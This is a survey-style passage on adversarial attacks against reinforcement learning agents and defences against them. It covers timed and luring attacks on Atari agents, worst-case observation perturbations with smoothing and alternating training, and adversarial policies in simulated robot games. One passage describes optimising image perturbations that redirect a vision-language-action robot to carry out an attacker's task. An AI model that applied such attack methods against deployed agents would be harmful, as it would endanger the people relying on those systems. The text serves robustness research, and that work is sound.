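According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), the gap rule takes one run of the network, while the look-ahead method first requires training a prediction model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on about 20 million frames and had to define danger separately for each game. They also trained a second agent to choose when to attack and which wrong actions to cause, and rewarded it with whatever reward the victim lost. That approach needs no definition of danger and took three steps in Pong and Breakout.

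### Timed attacks in 2025 and 2026

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the 2017 attacks on the game Breakout. Their victims included DQN agents and agents trained with PPO, a close relative of TRPO. The table gives average scores over ten runs. In the black-box tests, the attacker computed the perturbations on a substitute agent.

| Attack | DQN, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, white-box | PPO, black-box |
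|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.83 | 355.83 | 426.58 | 426.58 |
| FGSM | 34.30 | 118.32 | 40.56 | 130.26 |
| Kos and Song | 31.45 | 88.46 | 38.42 | 95.42 |
| Lin and colleagues | 57.68 | 68.32 | 44.36 | 69.21 |
| He and colleagues | 6.56 | 28.32 | 6.88 | 20.21 |

All three old attacks still removed most of the agent's score when the attacker had its weights. Lin and colleagues' attack transferred best, but its timing may not be the reason, since the original version also computes its perturbations with a stronger method than FGSM.

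The attack by He and colleagues uses a network that generates each perturbation from the frames, actions and perturbations so far. Its advantage over earlier attacks was larger against agents with defences. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an adversarially trained DQN agent scored 17.88 without an attack, 16.08 under FGSM, 15.12 under Lin and colleagues' timed attack and −10.21 under He and colleagues' attack.

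In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) still use the gap between the best and worst actions to decide when to attack, but they compute it from the action values without the softmax. Their attack uses an image generator to redraw the frame so that it shows something else, such as a pedestrian crossing with no pedestrians, rather than adding faint noise within a perturbation budget.

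When this attack altered only 25% of the frames, a DQN agent's score in Pong fell from 21 to −20.8, almost the worst possible. Altering the same share was far less effective in the shooting game Doom, where it lowered the score from 75.4 to 55.0, while altering every frame lowered it to −354.

A second version of the attack shows the agent an imaginary game that stays consistent from frame to frame. With the same 25% limit, it brought Pong scores down to −20 or lower, even against agents with five different defences. The limit here applies only to the frames that push the agent towards a bad action. The attack also replaces the frames in between, because a sudden return to the real game would reveal the attack.

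### Luring the agent to a chosen state

Because actions determine what happens next, an attacker can also try to lead an agent somewhere in particular, such as driving a car into a chosen obstacle. Lin and colleagues called this the "enchanting attack". It combines a network that predicts future frames with a search over possible actions:

1. Sample 2,000 sequences of actions and predict the frame that each would lead to.
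2. Keep the 400 sequences whose final frames come closest to the target frame.
3. Sample new sequences that resemble these 400, and repeat the selection several times.
4. Take the best sequence found and perturb the current frame so that the agent chooses its first action.
5. After the agent has acted, plan again from the new frame.

The last step matters because a perturbation can fail or the prediction can be wrong, and a plan made only at the start would then no longer fit the situation.

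To avoid choosing targets by hand, Lin and colleagues saved the game, played random actions for a set number of steps and used the resulting frame as the target. They restored the saved game and launched the attack. They counted the attack as a success if the final frame was close enough to the target, pixel by pixel. For targets less than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did poorly in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear at random and make future frames hard to predict.

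These figures show that an attacker can steer an agent over short distances, but they are little evidence that an attacker could steer it into a disaster. The targets were ordinary situations that random play had reached. Similar pixels also do not guarantee a similar situation, since a ball just in front of the paddle and a ball just behind it produce almost the same image. Lin and colleagues do not report how often an agent would have ended up near the target without an attack, which would matter most for targets only a few steps away.

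Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, used a reward defined by the attacker instead of a target frame, and perturbed the frames so that the victim pursued that reward. A reward is more flexible because the attacker can reward a lasting pattern of behaviour as well as reaching a particular state.

Researchers later applied the same idea to robots that follow written instructions. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to make a robot carry out the attacker's task while it still receives the user's instruction. They either add one fixed perturbation to every camera image or cover part of each image with a patch. Both methods require access to the model's weights.

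In earlier attacks of this kind, attackers recorded the robot performing their task and then looked for a perturbation that reproduced the recorded actions. But once the perturbation changes an early movement, the robot reaches positions that are not in the recording. In one test scene, three perturbations matched the recorded actions more closely than the one from Ye and colleagues, but all three failed when the robot moved, while Ye and colleagues' succeeded.

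Ye and colleagues instead run the robot under the current perturbation and record the positions it reaches. For each selected position, they find the action the same model would take if given the attacker's instruction, and adjust the perturbation to produce that action. They then run the robot again, because the adjustment has changed its path. In each round, they concentrate on the point where the robot stopped making progress, since improving how it places an object is useless if it never grasps the object. They also keep training on the earlier steps, because a perturbation that fixes the grasp could otherwise disrupt the robot's movement toward the object.

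## Worst-case attacks on an agent's observations and training against them

The 2017 attacks on Atari agents used rules of thumb to decide when to attack and which action to cause. They showed that an agent could lose badly, but not how badly it could lose in the worst case. From 2020, researchers worked out how to calculate or learn the most damaging attack within a perturbation budget, and trained agents to withstand it.

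Much of this work uses simulated robots that earn reward mainly for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, and HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner. Each robot's observation is a list of numbers (11 for Hopper, 111 for Ant) instead of an image, and the attacker may change each number slightly.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker to this model. Before the agent acts, the attacker replaces the agent's observation of s with a false state ŝ from a set B(s), usually the states within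 a small distance of s. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state and reward still depend on s. In their illustration, a car with a wrong GPS reading plans a route that would be safe from its reported position, and crashes into a wall.

For an agent with a fixed policy π, the lowest value that an attacker can force from state s satisfies a worst-case Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

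The action probabilities depend on the false state, while the transitions and rewards depend on the true one. We can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V, computing the right-hand side for every state, and using the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so the guesses converge on the true worst-case values.

Zhang and colleagues used a game with three states to show how much an attacker changes the best way to play. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next one, and state 1 follows state 3. Moving on from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3 earns one point. The other three actions earn nothing. With γ = 0.99, earning a point on every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker can show the agent any of the three states.

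| Policy | Value from states 1, 2, 3 without attack | Value under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 34, 33, 33 | 34, 33, 33 |
| Choose at random | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The policy that is optimal without an attack depends on knowing the state, so the attacker can reverse every choice by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. An agent that acts at random chooses actions with the same probabilities whatever it observes, so changing its observations has no effect.

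The game also has no memoryless policy (one that reacts only to the current observation) that is best from all three starting states. To keep the full 100 points from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay there. If it ever moved on when shown state 1, the attacker could show it state 1 in the other two states and lower its score. It must therefore stay in state 1 too, where staying scores 0 and acting at random scores 50. Someone who knows how often games start in each state can still rank the policies. If all three are equally likely, always staying averages 67 points under attack and acting at random averages 50.

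### Smoothing the policy

The exact calculation needs a small number of states and known transition probabilities, which robots and Atari games do not offer. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a property that a neural network could learn. They proved that an attacker can lower an agent's value by at most

α · D, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (the largest reward in absolute size)

and D, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest shift in the agent's action probabilities that a false state can cause.

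This bound is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, while the total return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about half a percentage point. But it suggests training the agent to behave almost the same way in neighbouring states.

The training method, policy smoothing, adds a penalty to the usual loss. For a DQN agent whose normal action in state s is a*, the penalty is

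max over ŝ in B(s) of [ the highest Q(ŝ, a) among the other actions − Q(ŝ, a*) ],

with a lower limit so that the network gains nothing from widening an already safe lead. The penalty is negative only if a* stays ahead under every allowed perturbation. For robots, whose actions are continuous, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the actions the agent takes at s and at ŝ.

Ordinary gradient steps starting from ŝ = s can't find the worst ŝ for a robot, because the distance and its gradient are both zero there and the steps never move. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the steps or computed an upper bound on the distance over all of B(s) at once, layer by layer, much as interval bound propagation does for synonyms.

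They tested agents with five attacks. One adds random noise, and another is guided by the value estimate that the agent learned in training. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the false state that changes the agent's action most. The robust Sarsa (RS) attack trains a separate estimate of action values and uses it to search for the false state that triggers the worst action. The last attack combines RS and MAD. The table gives average returns for Hopper and for Humanoid, a person-shaped robot with 376 numbers in each observation. The attacker could change each number by up to 0.075 after normalisation.

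| Agent | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, strongest attack | Humanoid, no attack | Humanoid, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 5,271 | 884 |
| PPO, attacked on half of training steps | 174 | 42 | 234 | 98 |
| PPO, attacked on all training steps | 6 | 4 | 141 | 113 |
| Smoothed PPO, noisy steps | 3,523 | 1,403 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Smoothed PPO, upper bounds | 3,704 | 1,224 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

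Random noise within the same budget only reduced the ordinary Hopper's return to 2,915, so the stronger attacks do most of their damage by choosing the direction of the changes. Smoothing more than doubled Humanoid's resistance and improved its normal performance, but the smoothed Hopper still lost more than half of its return under attack.

Adversarial training, the most durable defence for image classifiers, failed badly here. A classifier that trains on attacked images still receives the correct label each time, but an agent has to gather its own experience. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent under too strong an attack may never solve the task, and so loses the feedback it needs to improve. The attack used in this training was also poorly aimed, because it looked for a false state that the agent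 would rate as bad instead of one that would lead to a bad action in the true state.

This kind of training does not always make normal performance collapse. When the researchers repeated it for a paper the next year, their Hopper agent scored 2,755 without an attack. Under the strongest attack it scored only 291, while ordinary PPO, which had no such training, scored 636 in the same test.

On Atari games, Zhang and colleagues attacked every frame with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file. In Pong, the attack cut an ordinary DQN agent's score from +21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. An agent trained with attacks on half of its frames scored 10.1 normally and −21 under attack, while smoothed agents scored +21 with or without the attack. In BankHeist, an ordinary agent's score fell from 1,308 to 56 under attack, while the score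 of an agent smoothed with upper bounds fell only from 1,235 to 1,232.

### Learning the most damaging attack

MAD and RS are still rules of thumb. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used the fact that a fixed agent is, from the attacker's point of view, just another part of the environment. The attacker observes the true state s, and its "action" is the false state ŝ. The world then moves to s′ with probability

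Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a),

and the attacker receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so its best policy is the most damaging attack, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can look for it:

1. Observe the true state and choose a small change to it.
2. Clip the change to the budget and show the agent the result.
3. Let the agent act, and record the negative of its reward.
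4. After a batch of steps, update the attacker's network and start again.

The attacker doesn't need gradients from the agent's network, but must be able to run the agent many times and know its rewards. The attack is provably the worst possible only if the search finds the optimal attacker, and training a neural network may produce a weaker one. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each agent and reported the most damaging one.

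With a budget of 0.15, RS reduced an ordinary Ant's return from 5,687 to 268 and HalfCheetah's from 7,117 to 489. RS stopped the robots from moving, while the learned attacks made them run in the wrong direction, which lowered their returns to −872 and −660. Smoothed agents were also less robust than they had seemed. A smoothed Ant's return was 3,412 under RS but 2,511 under the learned attack.

Many attackers cannot practise like this because they have no access to the environment. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) proposed a greedy attack for them that needs only the agent's policy. It looks for the false state that makes the agent favour actions it would normally be unlikely to take. Wang proves that this is equivalent to minimising the expected action value when the agent plays optimally and its action probabilities are a softmax of the action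 values. Against adversarially trained agents, the attack did clearly more damage than two older attacks in Space Invaders, but the three differed little in Boxing, a simpler game.

### Fragile networks and fragile plans

An agent can fail because its network mishandles a slightly altered observation, or because its plan does not tolerate errors. To isolate the second cause, Zhang and colleagues built a grid of squares with a target worth 1 point and traps that cost 1 point each. The agent stored the best move for every square in a table instead of using a neural network, and it always reached the target when it was not attacked. An attacker who could report a neighbouring square instead of the true one made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly.

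Memory helps the agent here, whereas smoothing cannot, because there is no network to smooth. If the attacker's strategy is fixed, the agent faces a world that it observes only indirectly, and earlier observations and moves help it work out where it is. The researchers used a planning program to compute a policy with eight memory states for this grid, and it achieved an almost perfect score under the same attack. They did not let the attacker adapt to the new policy.

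Exact planning is feasible only for small problems. For robots, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent an LSTM and used a method they called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The agent trains for a while against the current attacker, then the attacker trains against the new agent, and the cycle repeats. The table gives returns for Ant and HalfCheetah, including the lowest return under six types of attack.

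| Agent | Ant, no attack | Ant, lowest | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| PPO with LSTM | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| Smoothed PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and smoothing | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone gave no protection, because an agent trained without an attacker doesn't learn to distrust its observations. ATLA alone barely helped Ant, where small changes to the 111 numbers in each observation can probably still change the network's output a lot. The combination did best, which fits the idea that an agent's network and its plan can fail separately. It also takes more training. The researchers used 5 million steps for HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

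### Cheaper attackers and training without one

A learned attacker has to choose a change for every number in the observation, which is hard when the observation is an image with thousands of pixels. In PA-AD, an attack from 2022, the learned component only chooses a direction in which to push the agent's behaviour, and a gradient step then finds the change to the observation that pushes it that way. Unlike the 2021 attack, PA-AD needs white-box access.

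Researchers also put PA-AD in the attacker's place in alternating training. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, found that a Walker2d agent trained this way scored well under attack but had learned to hop on one leg. They suspected that it had adapted to its particular opponent. Their own method, WocaR-RL, does without an opponent and estimates the worst case from experience that the agent has already stored. The estimate follows the equation

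Q(s, a) = average of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ],

where A(s′) is the set of actions that some allowed perturbation could make the agent take in the next state s′.

Suppose an action earns 1 point and leads to a state with three possible actions, whose worst-case values are 10, 8 and −50, and let γ = 0.9. If the attacker can cause only the first two, the original action has a worst-case value of 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. If the attacker can also cause the third, that value falls to 1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −44. The agent can improve its worst case by smoothing its network, which shrinks the set A of actions the attacker can cause, or by choosing a route that avoids the dangerous state. WocaR-RL trains the agent to do both, along with performing well when there is no attack.

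It also smooths some states more than others, weighting each state by the difference between its highest and lowest action values. Lin and colleagues used nearly the same measure in 2017 to decide when to attack.

In BankHeist, with a perturbation budget of 3/255, a smoothed DQN agent scored 1,176 under the PGD attack but only 489 under PA-AD. WocaR-RL scored 1,214 under PGD and 754 under PA-AD, and it trained in about 18 hours, compared with 35 for the smoothed agent. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL needed half as many training steps as ATLA.

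### Earlier robustness scores under later attacks

In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) retested older defences under a common set of attacks. They trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median performance. The table gives their results for Walker2d with a budget of 0.05.

| Agent | No attack | RS (2020) | Learned attack (2021) | PA-AD (2022) |
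|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,662 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| Smoothed PPO | 4,875 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| WocaR-RL | 4,226 | 3,358 | 2,385 | 1,064 |

Judged by RS alone, WocaR-RL kept about four fifths of its return, but PA-AD left it with a quarter. That was practically the same as the smoothed agent's result, given that scores varied by about 1,000 points from episode to episode. The smoothed agent did better under the learned attack than under RS. In theory no attack can beat the best learned one, so the search for it had evidently fallen short. An agent's robustness score is therefore an upper estimate, as it is for an image classifier, and only the lowest score over several attacks is very informative.

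### Proofs about actions and about returns

An agent smoothed with upper bounds can avoid this race, because the same bounds can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes its action on a given frame. Zhang and colleagues could prove this for every frame in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of frames in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. If the proof covers every frame of a game, no attack within the budget can change the score. Another smoothed agent, trained with PGD instead of bounds, played Pong just as well under attack, but its actions could not be proved safe on any frame.

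These guarantees have a narrow scope and held for a budget of 1/255. Liang and colleagues report that at 3/255, PA-AD lowered a smoothed Pong agent's average score to 18.7. If the proof fails on even one frame, the attacker may be able to change the agent's action there and lead the game into unchecked situations. Even an action that looks safe can lead to a state where the next attack does great harm. Zhang and colleagues consider a guaranteed return impossible for most tasks because the environment and its rewards are too complex.

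WocaR-RL's equation concerns the long-term return, and in theory its solution is the exact worst case. In practice, the program cannot list the reachable actions exactly, so it uses a somewhat larger set, which makes the result a lower bound on the worst-case return. A neural network then estimates that bound from samples. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the estimate rose and fell with the actual return under PA-AD, but on a different scale. The estimate is useful for guiding training, but it does not certify a minimum score.

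Other researchers have adapted randomised smoothing, the majority-vote method that *SAFER* applies to text, to give guarantees for trained agents. Liang and colleagues describe this work as mostly theoretical.

### The price of preparing for the worst

Training directly for the highest worst-case return tends to produce timid agents. Li and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary PPO:

| Robot | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary: lowest | Worst-case training: no attack | Worst-case: lowest |
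|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

The normally optimal policy in the three-state game is worthless under attack, which suggests that such a conflict is unavoidable. But the attacker in that game is allowed to disguise a state as one that calls for the opposite action. Li and colleagues start from earlier work that allows only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. Under that condition, a best robust policy exists and is the same as the normally optimal one. It is less clear whether real tasks meet the condition. In robot control, a slightly different joint angle may well call for a slightly different force.

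If both goals share the same best policy, the poor results must come from the search for it. Li and colleagues argue that the strongest attacker makes moderately good but fragile policies perform very badly. An agent that improves in small steps cannot pass through these policies to reach better ones, so it gets stuck at a policy that is safe but earns little. Even in a game with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies got stuck this way.

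Their remedy, BARPO, trains against a weaker attacker, which tries to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible instead of minimising its return. The MAD attack from 2020 has the same aim. Combined with some ordinary training, BARPO produced a Walker2d agent that scored 4,732 without an attack and 2,699 under PA-AD, the most damaging of six attacks. On HalfCheetah the figures were 4,837 and 3,181. The gain was small on Hopper, where the lowest score was 1,340, compared with 1,286 for the smoothed agent.

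Schott and colleagues instead adjust the strength of the attack to the situation. In their example, an agent on open ground can recover even if the attacker hides almost everything, but the same attack makes the task impossible on a narrow bridge. Training should teach the agent to take a slightly longer way round if there is one. Otherwise, the attack has to be mild enough on the bridge for the agent to learn how to cross.

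Reward-preserving attacks are limited so that an agent that adapts to the attack can still recover at least a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and the normal return. If a state is worth 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 requires that a return of 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 remain achievable. In a small grid world where the attacker interfered with the agent's movements, classical worst-case planning was so pessimistic that the agent avoided the path to the goal, but with α = 0.3 it went to the goal.

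Nobody knows these values exactly for a robot, so Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the return for each attack strength. At each step, the program uses these predictions to find the greatest strength that still preserves enough reward, then draws the actual strength from a distribution based on that figure. They used this method to train a HalfCheetah agent that could already run for another 30 million steps. Agents trained at one fixed strength resisted attacks of that strength but did poorly against much weaker or stronger ones. Varying the strength at random helped, and the new method with α = 0.6 worked better still, both with and without an attack. They tested only one robot, with three training runs per setting.

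### Benchmarks and agents with world models in 2026

Most studies of agents still use their own code, budgets and attacks, which makes results hard to compare. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) offer a shared test library and run 192 combinations of attack and defence on agents for a lunar landing task and a motorway driving task. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and one that alters only the most influential inputs. The seven defences all process the observation before it reaches the agent, for example by rounding it, adding noise or discarding outliers.

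Some of these defences harmed the agent more than the attacks did. Averaging the last three observations worked consistently well. But this library computes the attack's perturbation from the agent alone and applies the defence afterwards, so an attacker who accounted for the averaging might do better.

*ARB4WM* includes such adaptive attacks. Its victims are four versions of Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and practises on sequences it has imagined. From each camera image, Dreamer updates an internal state, which it uses to choose actions, estimate values and predict what comes next. The benchmark covers ten robot-arm tasks and ten other control tasks, and gives a white-box attacker five possible aims:

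- change the probabilities of the agent's actions
- alter how uncertain the agent is about which action to take
- lower its estimate of the situation's value
- move its internal state away from the correct one
- make its predictions disagree with what it observes

The attacker can perturb every frame, half the episode or only occasional frames. Frequent perturbations were especially harmful. Compressing the image, smoothing it or adding noise recovered little of the lost performance once the attacker took the defence into account.

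## Simulated robots defeated by an opponent's movements

The attacks on agents described so far directly alter the agent's observations, either the frames on its screen or the readings from its sensors. An outsider can rarely do that, but can influence what an agent observes by acting in its environment. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car, and a trader can place orders that appear in other traders' market data. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker could defeat an agent through such actions alone. They trained opponents for simulated robots, and some of these opponents beat strong agents while lying on the ground.

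### The victim as part of the environment

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular victim lose, using only legal actions in the environment they share. In a two-player game, the next state depends on what both players do. Write T(s′|s, a, v) for the probability of moving from state s to s′ when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v. If the victim's policy π never changes, the attacker faces the probabilities

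T′(s′|s, a) = Σᵥ π(v|s) · T(s′|s, a, v).

Suppose a runner dodges left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. If an attacker who leans left stops 80% of left dodges and 10% of right dodges, leaning left works in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59% of cases. The attacker can learn this by trial and error, without knowing how the runner decides.

The victim is fixed, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and solve an ordinary one-player learning problem, as in Zhang and colleagues' learned attack on observations. The attacker can play unlimited games and see the victim's actions, but not its weights or internal activity. Gleave and colleagues justify assuming a fixed victim by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

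### Winning without standing up

The victims came from a collection of agents that Bansal and colleagues had published in 2018 for contests in a physics simulator. Each robot observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four games:

- You Shall Not Pass: a human-shaped runner tries to reach a line behind a human-shaped blocker.
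- Kick and Defend: a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper.
- Sumo Humans: two human-shaped robots meet on a round platform, and one wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants: the same contest between four-legged robots.

Bansal and colleagues had trained the victims for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which agents improve by playing against copies of themselves or, as here, older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

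In You Shall Not Pass, the attacking blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact. The attacking goalkeeper in Kick and Defend never stood up either.

A robot that falls in Sumo Humans loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the platform. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents won.

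The 86% win rate came from the best of five attackers that started from different random weights. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) and *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack on You Shall Not Pass, and their attackers won only about half of the games. A single training run may therefore gain little over a normal blocker, although a real attacker could train several times and keep the best result.

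### Blinding the victim

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost only because an opponent on the floor was unfamiliar to agents that had only faced standing ones. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests. In Kick and Defend they won up to 50%, so the victims there were easier to disrupt.

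They then blinded the runner by replacing the opponent's true position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often each runner won.

| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 14% |
| Blinded | 22% | 99% |

Blinding the runner made it much worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the attacker. An ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information, because it can ignore what doesn't help. This runner evidently reacted badly to what it saw, and the attacker hardly obstructed it physically.

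Guo and colleagues repeated the test with Gleave and colleagues' attack and a stronger one of their own. They also added the strategy game StarCraft II. The table gives the share of games the victim won or drew.

| Game | Gleave's attack: sighted | Gleave's attack: blinded | Guo's attack: sighted | Guo's attack: blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 48% | 97% | 26% | 98% |
| Kick and Defend | 45% | 97% | 14% | 94% |
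| Sumo Humans | 65% | 68% | 53% | 67% |
| Sumo Ants | 91% | 95% | 86% | 87% |
| StarCraft II | 64% | 98% | 2% | 24% |

The results strongly support the explanation for the first two games. In Sumo Humans, blinding the victim barely helped against the original attack, so the kneeling robot probably won for more physical reasons, such as being hard to knock over. In Guo and colleagues' version of Sumo Ants, a fall from the platform without contact counted as a draw. Their attacker exploited this rule by jumping off, and avoided defeat in about 88% of games.

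Their attack maximises the attacker's expected return minus the victim's, whereas the original attack by Gleave and colleagues maximised only the attacker's return. The two goals are equivalent in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. But many games also reward players for intermediate steps or penalise both for a draw, so an attacker can collect reward without harming its opponent. In StarCraft II, the new goal raised the attacker's win rate from 31% to 98%.

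### Unusual activity and the number of inputs

Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the internal activity of each victim's network during games against a normal opponent, then measured how probable the network's activity was against other opponents. Activity was least probable against the attacker, but it was only slightly more probable against the random opponent. Since the random opponent usually lost, unusual activity cannot be enough to make a victim fail. The attacker must have found particular positions that also led to bad actions.

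The number of inputs under the attacker's control may matter too. A human-shaped opponent's position takes up 24 numbers in the victim's observation, and a four-legged Ant's takes up 15. The attack worked much less well in Sumo Ants, which fits the finding from image research that small changes across many inputs can add up. But an Ant is also harder to topple, so comparing the two bodies does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

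Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, made a cleaner comparison using a game called Simple Push. One player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. The attack failed on the original game. They then let the players send each other one of 50 symbols and left the rest of the game unchanged. An attacker who knew the target now scored almost twice as much as a player trained by self-play, because the extra inputs gave it a way to mislead its opponent.

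### A cycle that self-play can miss

Players of many games can be ranked so that a higher-ranked one reliably beats a lower-ranked one. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ranking, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. You Shall Not Pass looks like a game of skill, but its results also form a cycle:

- The attacker beats the original runner in 86% of games.
- The original runner beats the normal blocker in 53%.
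- The normal blocker beats the blinded runner in 78%.
- The blinded runner beats the attacker in 99%.

This cycle has four members because a runner can only play against a blocker. Neither runner is better overall, but a mixture of the two is safer than either. A runner that secretly used the original policy in two thirds of games and the blinded one in the rest would win about 43% against both blockers. If the blocker also mixed its two policies in the right proportion, the two sides would be in a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its own mixture.

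Self-play does not necessarily find such an equilibrium. An agent that adapts to its latest opponent may forget how to beat an earlier one, and training can cycle through strategies without producing a stronger player. *AgilePE* (2026), a paper on training drones to chase each other, lists cycling and forgetting among the known faults of simple self-play. Training can also stop at a local equilibrium, where neither side gains from a small change but a very different opponent would still win. Gleave and colleagues' attackers started from random networks, so they could find strategies very different from any the victims had met.

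### Retraining against a known attacker

The obvious defence is to keep training the victim against its attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced the forgetting, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

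Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each retrained runner, and each new attacker won at least as often as the first one had. The new attackers tripped the runner by lying in its path, whereas the first had made it fall without contact. Gleave and colleagues took this change as a hopeful sign, because the retrained runner had at least become harder to confuse.

Guo and colleagues also retrained on mixed games and saw less forgetting. Their runner won 93% of games against the attacker and 59% against a regular opponent, compared with 60% before retraining. But Czempin and Gleave point out that Guo and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the retrained victims, so the 93% measures resistance to a known opponent, much like a classifier's accuracy on old adversarial examples. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports the same sequence for a defended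 Go program.

### Many opponents, or an equilibrium

Czempin and Gleave suspected that one attacker at a time offers too little variety, so they trained an agent against a population of opponents. With n opponents, this takes n + 1 times as much computing as self-play. In Laser Tag, a game in which two players tag each other with light beams, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outperform an agent trained by self-play for 25 million. Training against 20 to 80 opponents generally raised the number of steps an attacker needed, though the results were noisy. In Simple Push, having more than two opponents made no significant difference.

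The defence makes an attack harder but not impossible. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a worse result for the fighting game Street Fighter, where new opponents trained against frozen agents succeeded about 94% of the time, even when those agents had trained in a league of varied opponents.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, argue that alternately retraining victim and attacker may never settle down, and search for a Nash equilibrium directly. If π₁* and π₂* are the two players' equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game and V is the first player's expected return, then

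V(π₁*, π₂*) ≤ V(π₁*, π₂) for every opponent policy π₂.

No opponent can push the first player below its result against π₂*, but that result may still be poor. In You Shall Not Pass, one of the two trained policies won only 24% of games against the other, so a player in that role could lose most games even with perfect equilibrium play. The proof also shows only that training eventually approaches an equilibrium, whereas real training has to stop. In tests on the same robot games and others, new attackers generally did no better than the opponent from training, and they no longer won by adopting strange postures.

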